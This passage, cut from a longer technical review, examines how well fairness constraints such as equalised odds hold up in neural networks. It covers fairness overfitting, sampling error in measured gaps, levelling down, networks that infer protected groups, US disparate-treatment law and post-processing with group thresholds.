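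The validation set, with about 44,700 images, is much more informative. The gap there was 0.007 both with and without the equalised odds penalty on training images, so the penalty had no measurable effect. But a gap that small leaves little to correct, which makes this a weak test of whether a penalty can work.

A network can also have equal AUCs for women and men and still violate separation badly. Adding the same amount to every woman's score leaves the AUC for women unchanged but can raise their true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold.

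Like FNNC, the equalised odds penalty as printed divides by the size of the whole group, which can hide a real gap. Suppose a condition affects 10% of men and 5% of women, and the network misses 20% of the affected men and 40% of the affected women. It then misses 2% of all men and 2% of all women, so the false negative term is 0.

The network also hadn't fitted all its labels. Its training AUC averaged about 0.95, ranging from 0.88 for one condition to nearly 1 for another, so a perfect fit can't explain all the results. Another possible explanation for the held-out results is that the penalties are bad proxies for the AUC gap, as Cherepanova and colleagues say. Penalties applied to validation images didn't narrow the gap even on those images. The study gives good reason to distrust a small training gap, but it doesn't establish that an equalised odds penalty makes separation worse on new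 patients.

### Sampling error in a measured gap

Error rates have a sampling error that is easy to calculate. For a true positive rate measured on n positives, the standard error is

√(TPR·(1 − TPR)/n).

If a group's true positive rate is 0.8, an estimate of it from 50 positives has a standard error of about 0.057. The difference between the estimates for two such groups has a standard error of 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.05, a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly would therefore fail the test more than half the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 would take 3,200 positives in each group.

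If the test set used by Chen and colleagues had the usual COMPAS composition, it contained roughly 500 Black and 250 white defendants recorded as reoffending. The standard error of the gap would then be about 0.04, so their gap of 0.07 would be less than two standard errors from 0. Overfitting may have contributed to the gap, but chance could account for most of it.

The training data also have sampling error. A constraint that brings the training gap to 0 with 50 positives per group can easily leave a gap of 0.08 in the population, even if the model is too simple to overfit in the usual sense. Comparing many models on validation data adds to the error, because the model with the smallest measured gap is often one whose sampling error cancelled its true gap. Its validation gap therefore tends to understate its true gap, and only a further test set gives an unbiased estimate.

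In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how much unfairness increases from training to new data. For equalised odds, they prove a bound on this increase that depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label and on how much information the trained model carries about its training data. All else equal, halving the size of that combination roughly doubles the bound. A large dataset can therefore give a poor guarantee if it contains few positive examples from one group.

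Experiments by Laakom and colleagues also show that demographic parity can overfit, even though a perfect fit to the training data doesn't make the constraint redundant. On COMPAS, networks trained with three different fairness methods all had larger demographic parity gaps on new data than in training, especially when the training set was small. With some methods, the increase was twice that seen in ordinary training. Part of the increase is sampling error, because the experiments average absolute gaps, which are biased upwards in finite samples.

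With 2,500 training cases, drawing half of each batch from each sex reduced one method's test gap in demographic parity from 0.026 to 0.003. The experiment didn't also balance the batches by label, which separation would require.

### When closing one gap opens another

One penalty in the X-ray study, equal loss on training images, did lower the average test gap, from 0.047 to 0.028. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap fell from 0.088 to 0.016. But Cherepanova and colleagues found that differences in AUC for consolidation between age groups had grown.

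A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 positives in each combination of sex and age.

| | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Older men | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Younger women | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Older women | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average for women rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the gap between the sexes closes. But the average for younger people rises from 0.7 to 0.9, while the average for older people stays at 0.7. All the improvement goes to younger women, and this satisfies a constraint on sex alone just as well as an improvement shared by all women.

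Cherepanova and colleagues argue that large networks are especially prone to this because their flexible boundaries can move around a cluster of similar images without affecting other images. The explanation fits their face recognition results, in which the wider margin for women lowered accuracy on a separate set of faces by 4.6 points for Asian people and 2.6 points for Indian people. The X-ray evidence is weaker, because the large fall in the gap between the sexes appeared on just 234 images, and splitting those by age leaves very few cases of consolidation in each group.

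Adding constraints for age would address the problem directly but increase sampling error. Two sexes, three age bands and two labels make 12 combinations, and the one with the fewest examples limits how accurately anyone can check the result.

### Stopping the network from fitting every label

Veldanda and colleagues varied model size to see when a penalty stops working. They used MinDiff, the main training method for fairness in TensorFlow's Responsible AI Toolkit. MinDiff targets equal opportunity, which here means equal false negative rates. It adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times a measure of the distance between the two groups' distributions of predicted probabilities for positives.

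On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, with sex as the protected attribute. Only 6% of the blond people in the photographs are men. Width is the number of channels in a network's first block, and networks with a width of 11 or more could fit every training label. The false negative gaps below are from test data, in percentage points.

| Width | Fits all training labels | Gap without MinDiff | Gap with MinDiff, λ = 1.5 |
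|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 19 | yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

MinDiff clearly helped the smallest network and had little or no effect on the widest. During training, a large network's prediction loss and false negative gap both reached 0 after about 20,000 steps, as expected when a network fits its training data perfectly.

The other dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the protected attribute. The model was logistic regression on up to 10,000 random features of the output of a fixed pre-trained network. MinDiff stopped working at around 400 features, when there were enough to fit every training label. The prediction loss was convex and the score was linear in the trained parameters, so the failure comes from the model's capacity, and logistic regression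 has the same problem when it has enough features.

Veldanda and colleagues then tried to prevent the perfect fit. Early stopping ends training once the loss on validation data has risen for a set number of steps, usually before the network has fitted every label. Flooding replaces the prediction loss with

|loss − b| + b,

where b is a chosen "flood level". Above b, nothing changes. Below b, the sign of the gradient flips, so training pushes the loss back up. With b = 0.1, for example, a loss of 0.06 counts as 0.14. The loss hovers around b while MinDiff continues to act.

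Flooding doesn't guarantee that any training errors remain. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.905 has a loss of 0.1 and makes no mistakes. MinDiff can still have an effect then, because it compares distributions of probabilities, but a multiplier that responds to true error rates would fall to 0.

To compare the methods, Veldanda and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each sex, minimising error while keeping the false negative gap within 10 points. The table shows the resulting test error on CelebA, in percent.

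| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without MinDiff | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff with weak weight decay | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff with flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

For the widest network, flooding lowered the error from 6.07% to 4.67%, and early stopping did almost as well. The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, depended heavily on its strength, and a stronger setting raised the error to 6.57%. The best method also depended on the dataset. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding helped only a little.

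The comparison overstates MinDiff's benefit. The widest network's error was 5.76% without MinDiff and rose when MinDiff alone was added, so the fairer comparison is the fall from 5.76% to 4.67%. Regularisation alone may explain some of that fall, since the table has no regularised network without MinDiff. Indirect evidence suggests that MinDiff contributed. With early stopping, raising its weight from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the widest network's error from 5.45% to 4.70%, whereas without early stopping the error rose slightly.

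Meeting the 10-point limit also depended on the group thresholds. At a single threshold, the widest network trained with MinDiff alone still had a gap of about 42 points, so training had not reached equal opportunity by itself. The lower errors mean that group thresholds could correct a regularised network with a smaller loss of accuracy, but using them requires knowing each person's sex.

### Retraining only the last layer

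Another way to avoid a perfect fit is to constrain only a small part of the network. Mao and colleagues first trained a network without a constraint, then retrained only its last layer with the equalised odds penalty. This is close to constrained logistic regression on the features the network has already learned. The retraining data contained equal numbers of images from each combination of sex and hair colour.

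The table shows their CelebA results, averaged over 20 runs. The gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| What they trained | Gap, training | Gap, test | Weighted accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data, penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 |
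| Last layer, balanced data, penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 |

The first row is the clearest example of fairness overfitting in this literature. The network made no errors in training, so it satisfied separation perfectly there, but it had a gap of 0.499 on the test data. Retraining the last layer with both balanced data and the penalty reduced the test gap to 0.107 and lowered accuracy by about two points. This improvement is far too large to be due to chance, even though the test set has only 180 blond men, which gives a true positive rate near one half a standard error of about 0.037 for them. Averaging over 20 runs doesn't reduce this error, because every run used the same test images.

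As printed, the penalty divides by group size, the same error as in the X-ray study. The error is harmless here because the data are balanced so that half of each group is positive, and dividing by group size therefore only halves both gaps.

It is less clear why the method works. Mao and colleagues credit the small number of trainable parameters, but they found that retraining other parts of the network, except the input layer, also worked. The balanced set was also not really held out, because it used all 1,569 blond men in the training and validation sets, and the network had already seen most of them.

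More recent work suggests that retraining the last layer on held-out data helps mainly because those data are better balanced. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that holding data out was necessary for the best results. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues revised this view in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), where they varied the ratio of minority to majority cases separately in the original training data and the held-out data. Retraining generally helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When both were equally unbalanced, it brought no significant improvement.

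They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and attribute. For a yes-or-no task with two groups, these accuracies are the true positive and true negative rates of each group. If the lowest is w, all four lie between w and 1, so neither separation gap can exceed 1 − w. A worst-group accuracy of 0.9 therefore limits both gaps to 0.1. At 0.6, the limit is 0.4, which is too loose to show whether separation nearly holds.

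Held-out data are still useful when nobody has recorded the groups. One method that Hill and colleagues examine gives each held-out case a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, and ignoring an adjustment for class size, a case with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Minority cases tend to get more weight because the network gets them wrong more often. If the network has fitted the training data perfectly, p is close to 1 for every training case, so weighting those cases instead would give nearly equal weights and have almost no effect.

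### Setting thresholds on held-out data

Group thresholds are even harder to overfit than a last layer, since two groups need only two numbers. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a software toolkit built around this idea. The paper compares the toolkit with Fairlearn's implementation of the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, which enforces fairness on the training data. The models were decision trees and combinations of trees that fit every training label, so the comparison tests the same mechanism as one using an over-parameterised network. The gaps are differences in true positive rates, in percentage points.

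| Model and data | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Random forest, Adult | 0 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Boosted trees, heart attack patients | 0 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

OxonFair and the reductions method had the same test accuracy on Adult, but OxonFair's was two points lower on the heart attack data. Delaney and colleagues used default settings that fit the training data perfectly, and they acknowledge that careful tuning can avoid this problem on tabular data. Their comparison still shows that the reductions method can meet the constraint exactly in training and fail to meet it on new people.

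The approach also worked on images, reducing the average test gap across 14 CelebA attributes from 16.5 to 3.2 points. These thresholds worked while held-out penalties failed in the X-ray study, which suggests that held-out data help most when they determine only a few parameters. A whole network trained repeatedly on a held-out set can overfit that set too.

Results on text were less reliable. Delaney and colleagues used a pre-trained language model to detect hate speech on Twitter and set a 5-point limit on the validation gap between men and women. In three runs, each optimising a different measure of performance, the test gaps were 8.5, 2.1 and 7.3 points. These runs used an estimate of each person's sex. Using the recorded sex gave gaps of 6.0, 5.6 and 13.0 points, so poor estimates were not the main problem. Delaney and colleagues blame the small number of positive examples, which makes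 the validation gap unreliable.

One remedy is to require a smaller gap on the validation data than the limit that has to hold in practice. With 800 positives in each group and true positive rates near 0.8, the gap has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Leaving a margin of two standard errors below a 5-point limit therefore means requiring a validation gap of at most 1 point. With 50 positives per group, two standard errors come to 16 points, so no validation gap would be small enough to leave the same margin below a 5-point limit.

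## How do constrained networks reach parity?

A small gap between groups on held-out data doesn't show how the network narrowed it or who was made worse off. A network can infer each person's group from the other features and treat the groups differently. It can also perform worse for the better-served group, or for everyone. Almost all the evidence that networks infer group and treat people differently comes from work on demographic parity, while the evidence of worse performance also includes work on error rates.

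### Reconstructing the group from other features

Many constrained methods use the group during training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that withholding it may achieve little. If the features x determine the group s, so that s = g(x), then any rule F(x, s) equals F(x, g(x)), which depends only on x. A flexible enough model can therefore treat two groups differently without having the group as an input.

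If the features only partly reveal a person's group, the constrained model's adjustments depend on an imperfect proxy for it. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. Ordinary logistic regression was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A covariance constraint for demographic parity raised this ratio to 105% but lowered accuracy to 74%. The constrained model raised the ratio by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

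Logistic regression can use only a weighted sum of the features it receives, which limits how well it can guess. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and group A consists of the people for whom they match. No weighted sum with a single threshold identifies group A. But a network with two ReLU units can compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁),

which is 0 when the features match and 1 when they don't. Photographs give a network many more such combinations to work with.

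### Finding the group in the last layer

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether real networks do this in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*. They trained image networks on the CelebA photographs, using nine attributes such as smiling, young and male. One attribute served as the label and another as the protected attribute, which gave 72 pairs. To target demographic parity, they penalized the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, and they tried 12 penalty weights for each pair. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from φ(x), the output of the last layer before the score.

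In 71 of the 72 pairs, a heavier penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the label was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, the penalty, which was meant to make decisions independent of sex, raised the accuracy of recovering sex by more than 8 points, to 98%.

A network can contain this information without using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* found that how strongly a medical model encodes a sensitive attribute is a poor measure of how much it may use it. Lohaus and colleagues therefore compared the penalised networks with a model that uses the group openly. This model has two outputs, f(x) for the label and g(x) for the group, and combines them into the score

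f(x) + a₁·g(x) + a₂.

The second term raises or lowers a person's score according to their inferred group. Both outputs are linear in φ(x), so merging them into one gives a network with the same architecture as an ordinary one.

With suitable a₁ and a₂, the combined model matched a penalised network's decisions about as closely as a copy of that network retrained from a different random start. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g(x) with the median value for the other sex. For the fairest models predicting "attractive", this changed about 30% of decisions, while retraining the network changed roughly 7%. For "smiling", the penalty had narrowed the disparity only from about 0.15 to 0.10, and too few decisions changed to draw a conclusion.

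The 30% figure describes the imitation and may not hold for the penalised network, because two models can agree on real photographs and still respond differently if someone's apparent sex changes. But the close match and the last-layer results together are good evidence that the penalised networks were using inferred sex.

None of these experiments tested separation, but there is some reason to expect the same behaviour, since Lipton and colleagues show that the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates also uses a different threshold for each group. Delaney and colleagues have extended the merged two-output network to error rates such as the true positive rate, so a network can reach equal opportunity by inferring the group. However, a large network that fits the training labels perfectly already satisfies separation on the training data, though not necessarily demographic parity,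 so training for separation may not lead it to learn the group. Repeating the last-layer test with an equalised odds penalty would help show whether it does.

### The case for using the group openly

Lipton and colleagues argue that if a constrained model will treat groups differently anyway, it is better to do so explicitly, by setting a separate threshold for each group. Group thresholds are at least as accurate as any rule that reaches the same rates of positive predictions without using group membership. On US census data, the covariance constraint left women's rate of positive predictions at 29% of men's, while group thresholds brought it to 53% at the same accuracy. Group thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, so an employer would hire the most experienced women instead of favoring applicants with long hair as a proxy for gender.

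Thresholds are also easier to debate than penalty weights. A policymaker can see who gains and who loses when one group's threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas the effect of doubling a penalty weight is hard to foresee. But the accuracy result assumes that the true probabilities are known, and small or unrepresentative datasets may give poor estimates of them. Lipton and colleagues also say that their results do not directly apply to equality of opportunity.

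### Disparate treatment in US law

Openly using a person's group to make decisions can be illegal. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. The amendment therefore appears to forbid group-specific thresholds on hiring tests.

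It is less clear whether the law also forbids a network that does the same thing implicitly. In an appendix, *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* argues that this can amount to disparate treatment, because disparate treatment depends on how the system behaves, not on whether it receives the group as an input. It cites *Troupe v. May Department Stores* (1994), in which a federal appeals court recognised indirect evidence that similarly situated employees outside a protected group received systematically better treatment. On this argument, two applicants with the same unconstrained score are similarly situated, and a network trained with a fairness penalty may treat them differently because of their inferred sex. An employer could reply that the unconstrained score came from biased labels, so equal scores do not show that the applicants are similarly situated.

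Legal scholars disagree about whether fairness constraints are disparate treatment. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building non-discrimination into an algorithm's initial design is the safest course. Bent argued in 2019 that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if only the training process uses the data. Lohaus and colleagues think the answer depends on the system. They also think it likely that many constraints need not be disparate treatment, partly because constraints that match error rates ensure that a classifier is accurate enough for every group.

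The concern is therefore strongest for demographic parity in US employment, and weaker for separation. None of the court cases in the appendix involved a constrained network, so it is uncertain how a court would rule. Lohaus and colleagues note that European Union law gives more latitude to remedy indirect discrimination.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making performance worse for the better-served group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to it when it helps no one else. They imagine a lung cancer model with a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. A developer could narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients, which would find more cancers, or could level down by flagging fewer white patients, which would miss more cancers.

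Training for accuracy and equality together encourages the network to raise the lower rate and reduce the higher one. Changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy the least, because the model was barely confident in them, and both groups have some. Raising the lower rate all the way to the higher one would mean flagging people who are less and less likely to be ill, so the most accurate solution usually brings both rates to a point in between.

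Full separation restricts the choice of thresholds more than equal opportunity does, because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Suppose a model's scores can reach a true positive rate of 0.8 for men at a false positive rate of 0.1, but only 0.6 for women at the same false positive rate. A lower threshold for women could satisfy equal opportunity by raising their true positive rate to 0.8, but it would also raise their false positive rate. Separation would then require the men's false positive rate to rise to match. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) states that, in general, thresholds can equalise both error rates only at a point the least favoured group can reach. In its experiments, choosing thresholds for equalised odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-off group.

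Neural networks can do even worse. Zietlow and colleagues compared several fairness methods with ordinary training on CelebA. The table shows true positive rates on held-out images, in percent, averaged over 13 attributes. The two groups are men and women.

| Method | Better-served group, before → after | Worse-served group, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity penalty | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
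| Fair Mixup, a penalty that uses blended images | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Reweighting the images | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Separate outputs for each group | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |

The penalty removed 70% of the gap, but the network found fewer positives in both groups. The false positive gap also fell, from 4.0 to 1.3 points, so the network came closer to separation but got worse at detecting the attributes. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the penalty may only add noise to the gradients. That would reduce the gap because random or constant predictions satisfy separation.

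All seven existing methods in the study lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. Results for true positive rates were more mixed, since reweighting and separate outputs raised the lower rate. Levelling down is therefore common in these networks but not inevitable.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, repeated the comparison on seven image datasets with much more tuning. They favoured models that improved performance for both groups on the validation data, when there were any. On the test data, a penalty called GapReg still performed worse than ordinary training for both groups on five datasets. On the other two, it improved performance for the worse-served group but reduced it for the other group.

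One of the datasets, HAM10000, contains images of skin lesions, with age as the protected attribute. GapReg lowered the AUC for detecting malignancy from 88.8% to 85.6% in the better-served age group and from 84.7% to 82.6% in the other. The benchmark's equalised odds score, for which higher is better, rose from 87 to 98, and its demographic parity score rose from 81 to 97. If malignancy is more common in older patients, near-equality on both measures suggests that the network flagged very few people of any age.

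The problem also arises outside classification. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system Meta built to comply with a legal settlement on how it distributes ads across groups. The system improved results on the compliance measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified. In one of their examples, Benton County in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage, as a step towards extending the right to marry. Missing more cancers in one group has no comparable purpose, and people who report only the gap may not notice the additional missed cases.

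### Requiring that no group be harmed

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group, such as

TPR_s(θ) ≥ k for each group s.

Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet this constraint. In a demonstration on the Adult census data, as the minimum share of positive predictions increased step by step, the disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. These results are for training data, and the method adjusted thresholds instead of training a network. The multiplier methods could use the same constraint, with k − TPR_s(θ) as the violation. However, a model can meet a minimum true positive rate by flagging everyone, so a limit on false positives is also needed.

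Tan and colleagues instead compare each group with an ordinarily trained model:

loss_s(θ) ≤ loss_s(θ_ordinary) for each group s.

How much a constraint appears to harm a group depends on the metric. With the equal opportunity penalty in Zietlow and colleagues' study, the higher of the two groups' accuracies fell only from 94.46% to 94.42%, while the higher true positive rate fell by 18 percentage points. A rule against lowering accuracy would barely have registered the harm to that group. For separation, a rule against raising either error rate makes more sense.

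Such a rule may conflict with separation. If the men in the earlier example start with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, no threshold for women can equalize the rates without harming the men. Both requirements can hold only if the model becomes better at distinguishing positive from negative cases among women.

Zietlow and colleagues tried to achieve such an improvement with synthetic images. During training, they repeatedly found the combination of sex and label with the lowest accuracy on held-out data, then generated more images of it. With 160,000 training images, the lowest accuracy among these combinations rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so some of the improvement still came at the expense of other cases.

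A method can avoid harming either group without narrowing the performance gap between them. The most reliable method in Tan and colleagues' benchmark was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and ignores groups. It matched or improved on ordinary training for both groups on all seven datasets, but the gap widened on five.

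## Can separation be reached without constrained training?

If the decision maker knows each person's group, they can make an ordinary model satisfy separation after training by adjusting its decisions separately in each group, which is a form of post-processing. In the largest comparison on tabular data, this did at least as well as every method that changed the data or the training. There is much weaker evidence that the other two options, adversarial training and a projection layer at the end of the network, achieve separation.

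### The rates each group can reach

Hardt and colleagues start with a trained model's score and plot each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets a positive prediction, to (1, 1), where everybody does.

A fixed threshold puts a group at one point on its ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds for each person puts the group on the straight line between the two corresponding points. The group can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and its curve, as well as any point above the curve that lies on a straight line between two points on it.

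Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, so it can only be achieved where the two regions overlap. If one group's curve is higher everywhere, the best common point is usually on the lower curve. The group with the lower curve can then use a fixed threshold, but the other group needs random decisions to reach a point below its own curve. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, which two fixed thresholds can achieve if the curves have no jumps.

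The method uses only the score, the group and the true label, so it applies unchanged to a neural network. Overconfidence in the network doesn't matter, because stretching the scores without changing their order within a group leaves the group's curve the same.

### A worked correction

In the first worked example, group A had a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.80, and group B had 0.10 and 0.60. Suppose we have only the yes-or-no predictions. Group A can move along the line from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.80), and group B along the line from (0.10, 0.60) to (1, 1). The lines cross at a false positive rate of 0.156 and a true positive rate of 0.625, the common point with the fewest errors. To get there, we would

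- turn a random 22% of group A's positive predictions into negatives
- turn a random one in sixteen of group B's negative predictions into positives.

The table compares this correction with some alternatives for the same 400 people.

| Correction | FPR, A / B | TPR, A / B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 / 0.100 | 0.800 / 0.600 | 75 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.150 / 0.100 | 0.600 / 0.600 | 90 |
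| Separation within 0.05 | 0.164 / 0.114 | 0.656 / 0.606 | 88 |
| Exact separation | 0.156 / 0.156 | 0.625 / 0.625 | 95 |
| Exact separation, with a second threshold for B | 0.180 / 0.180 | 0.720 / 0.720 | 87 |

The last row assumes that the model's scores are available and that a lower threshold would give group B rates of 0.20 and 0.75. Using that threshold for a random 80% of group B gives both groups the same, better pair of rates, so the scores are worth keeping.

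Achieving exact separation from the yes-or-no predictions raises expected errors from 40 to 53 in group A and from 35 to 42 in group B. Using 301,536 US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalised odds.

### When correcting a trained model fails

Post-processing works well if the scores are good enough. Hardt and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at most 2√2·d higher than that of the best classifier that satisfies separation, where d measures how far the scores are from the true probabilities given a person's features and group. It is the largest difference, over all thresholds and all combinations of group and label, between the share of people whose score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is. If d is 0.02, the excess loss is at most 0.057. We can't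 compute d for a real network, though, because we don't know the true probabilities.

Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example in which post-processing fails badly. Half of the people have positive labels. The only feature, a yes-or-no value, matches the label for 80% of people, and group membership matches the label for 90%. The feature and group membership are independent given the label.

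A model that minimises the number of errors predicts from the group alone, because the group is more reliable than the feature when the two disagree. It predicts a positive for everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Its output contains no information except the group, so correcting that output can achieve separation only by treating everyone alike, which makes half the predictions wrong. Predicting from the feature alone would satisfy separation exactly with an error of 20%.

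This version places no restriction on the model class. The problem comes from the loss, which gives the model no reason to keep information that doesn't change its decisions. The hinge loss has the same effect. With the logistic or squared loss, an unrestricted model would learn the true probabilities:

| | Feature = 1 | Feature = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

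A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 then recovers the fair classifier.

In a second version, the correction fails even with the squared loss because the model class is restricted to linear models that are sparse (use few features) or whose weights have a small sum of absolute values. The best such model uses its limited capacity on the group and again leaves out the feature. Constrained training within the same class would produce a model that uses the feature instead.

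A large network trained with the logistic loss doesn't obviously have either problem. Very strong regularisation could recreate the second, since it also makes a network discard weaker features. The example still shows that a correction can't restore information the score has lost.

### Eleven thousand models

Researchers had proposed many methods as improvements on post-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because they often set exact post-processing against methods that satisfied separation only approximately, and because the methods started from models of different quality.

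To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt extended post-processing to any tolerance. A linear program chooses a point in each group's reachable region to minimize total error while keeping the differences between groups' rates within the tolerance. The third row of the correction table is an example.

They solve the second problem by "unprocessing", which means taking a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, while a fairness-trained model B has 77% and 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 79%, A probably has the better scores, and post-processing A to a gap of 0.05 should do at least as well as B.

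They trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey, each covering between 0.6 and 2.3 million people, and the sixth was a survey of medical expenditure. The base models were gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They tried each one alone and with compatible fairness methods, including the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. This gave 20 combinations, and they trained 50 versions of each on every dataset, using different settings.

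For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and post-processed it to a range of tolerances. On test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of the equalised odds gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The linear program used for post-processing usually took a few seconds, while the reductions method took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

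The result is strong evidence for tabular data, but it doesn't show that fairness methods are useless in training. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best scores had been trained with a fairness method, which Cruz and Hardt then undid. They suggest that such methods may sometimes help a model generalise, or may simply benefit from more computation.

It is also weaker evidence about neural networks. The best model was always based on gradient boosting, and the datasets contained no images or text. Cruz and Hardt think post-processing did well because the scores on these datasets were probably close to the true probabilities. This may not hold for a network trained on a few thousand X-rays.

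### Later tests of post-processing

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested the Fairlearn library's post-processing tool in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data. The equalised odds gap on test data fell in 15 of 21 combinations of model and evaluation. In one evaluation on law school records, gradient boosting's gap fell from 0.528 to 0.007.

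Three of the six failures were on loan data, where the gap was already between 0.005 and 0.073, so there was little to correct. The other three were with random forests, which can fit their training data almost perfectly, and Narla had set the thresholds on that same data. On student records, this raised one random forest's demographic parity gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while setting the thresholds on held-out data lowered it to 0.007. Thresholds for an over-parameterised network also need to be set on held-out data.

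Very small groups also distorted the results. The COMPAS test set included one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and gradient boosting started with a gap of 1.000. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, its gap was 0.296.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic records, generated with added noise to protect privacy. Post-processing was the most reliable stage to intervene, and equalised odds post-processing was stable across privacy levels. A variant designed to also preserve calibration gave the most variable results.

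Other researchers have tried to remove the need for group data at prediction time. *FRAPPE* (2023) does so by training a separate correction for a finished model, using the kind of penalised objective that others use to train the model itself. Its trade-offs between fairness and error were about as good as those from penalised training. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar result for its "fairness adjuster", which matched training-time methods almost exactly. Both results suggest that a fairness penalty can provide much of its benefit even when it is applied after the main model is trained.

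### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does change how the network learns, but it replaces the constraint with a second network. In the original version, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, this adversary tries to recover a person's group from the first network's output, and the first network pays a penalty when it succeeds. For separation, the adversary also receives the true label. The first network minimises

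loss(θ) − α·(adversary's loss),

where α is a fixed weight, while the adversary minimises its own loss.

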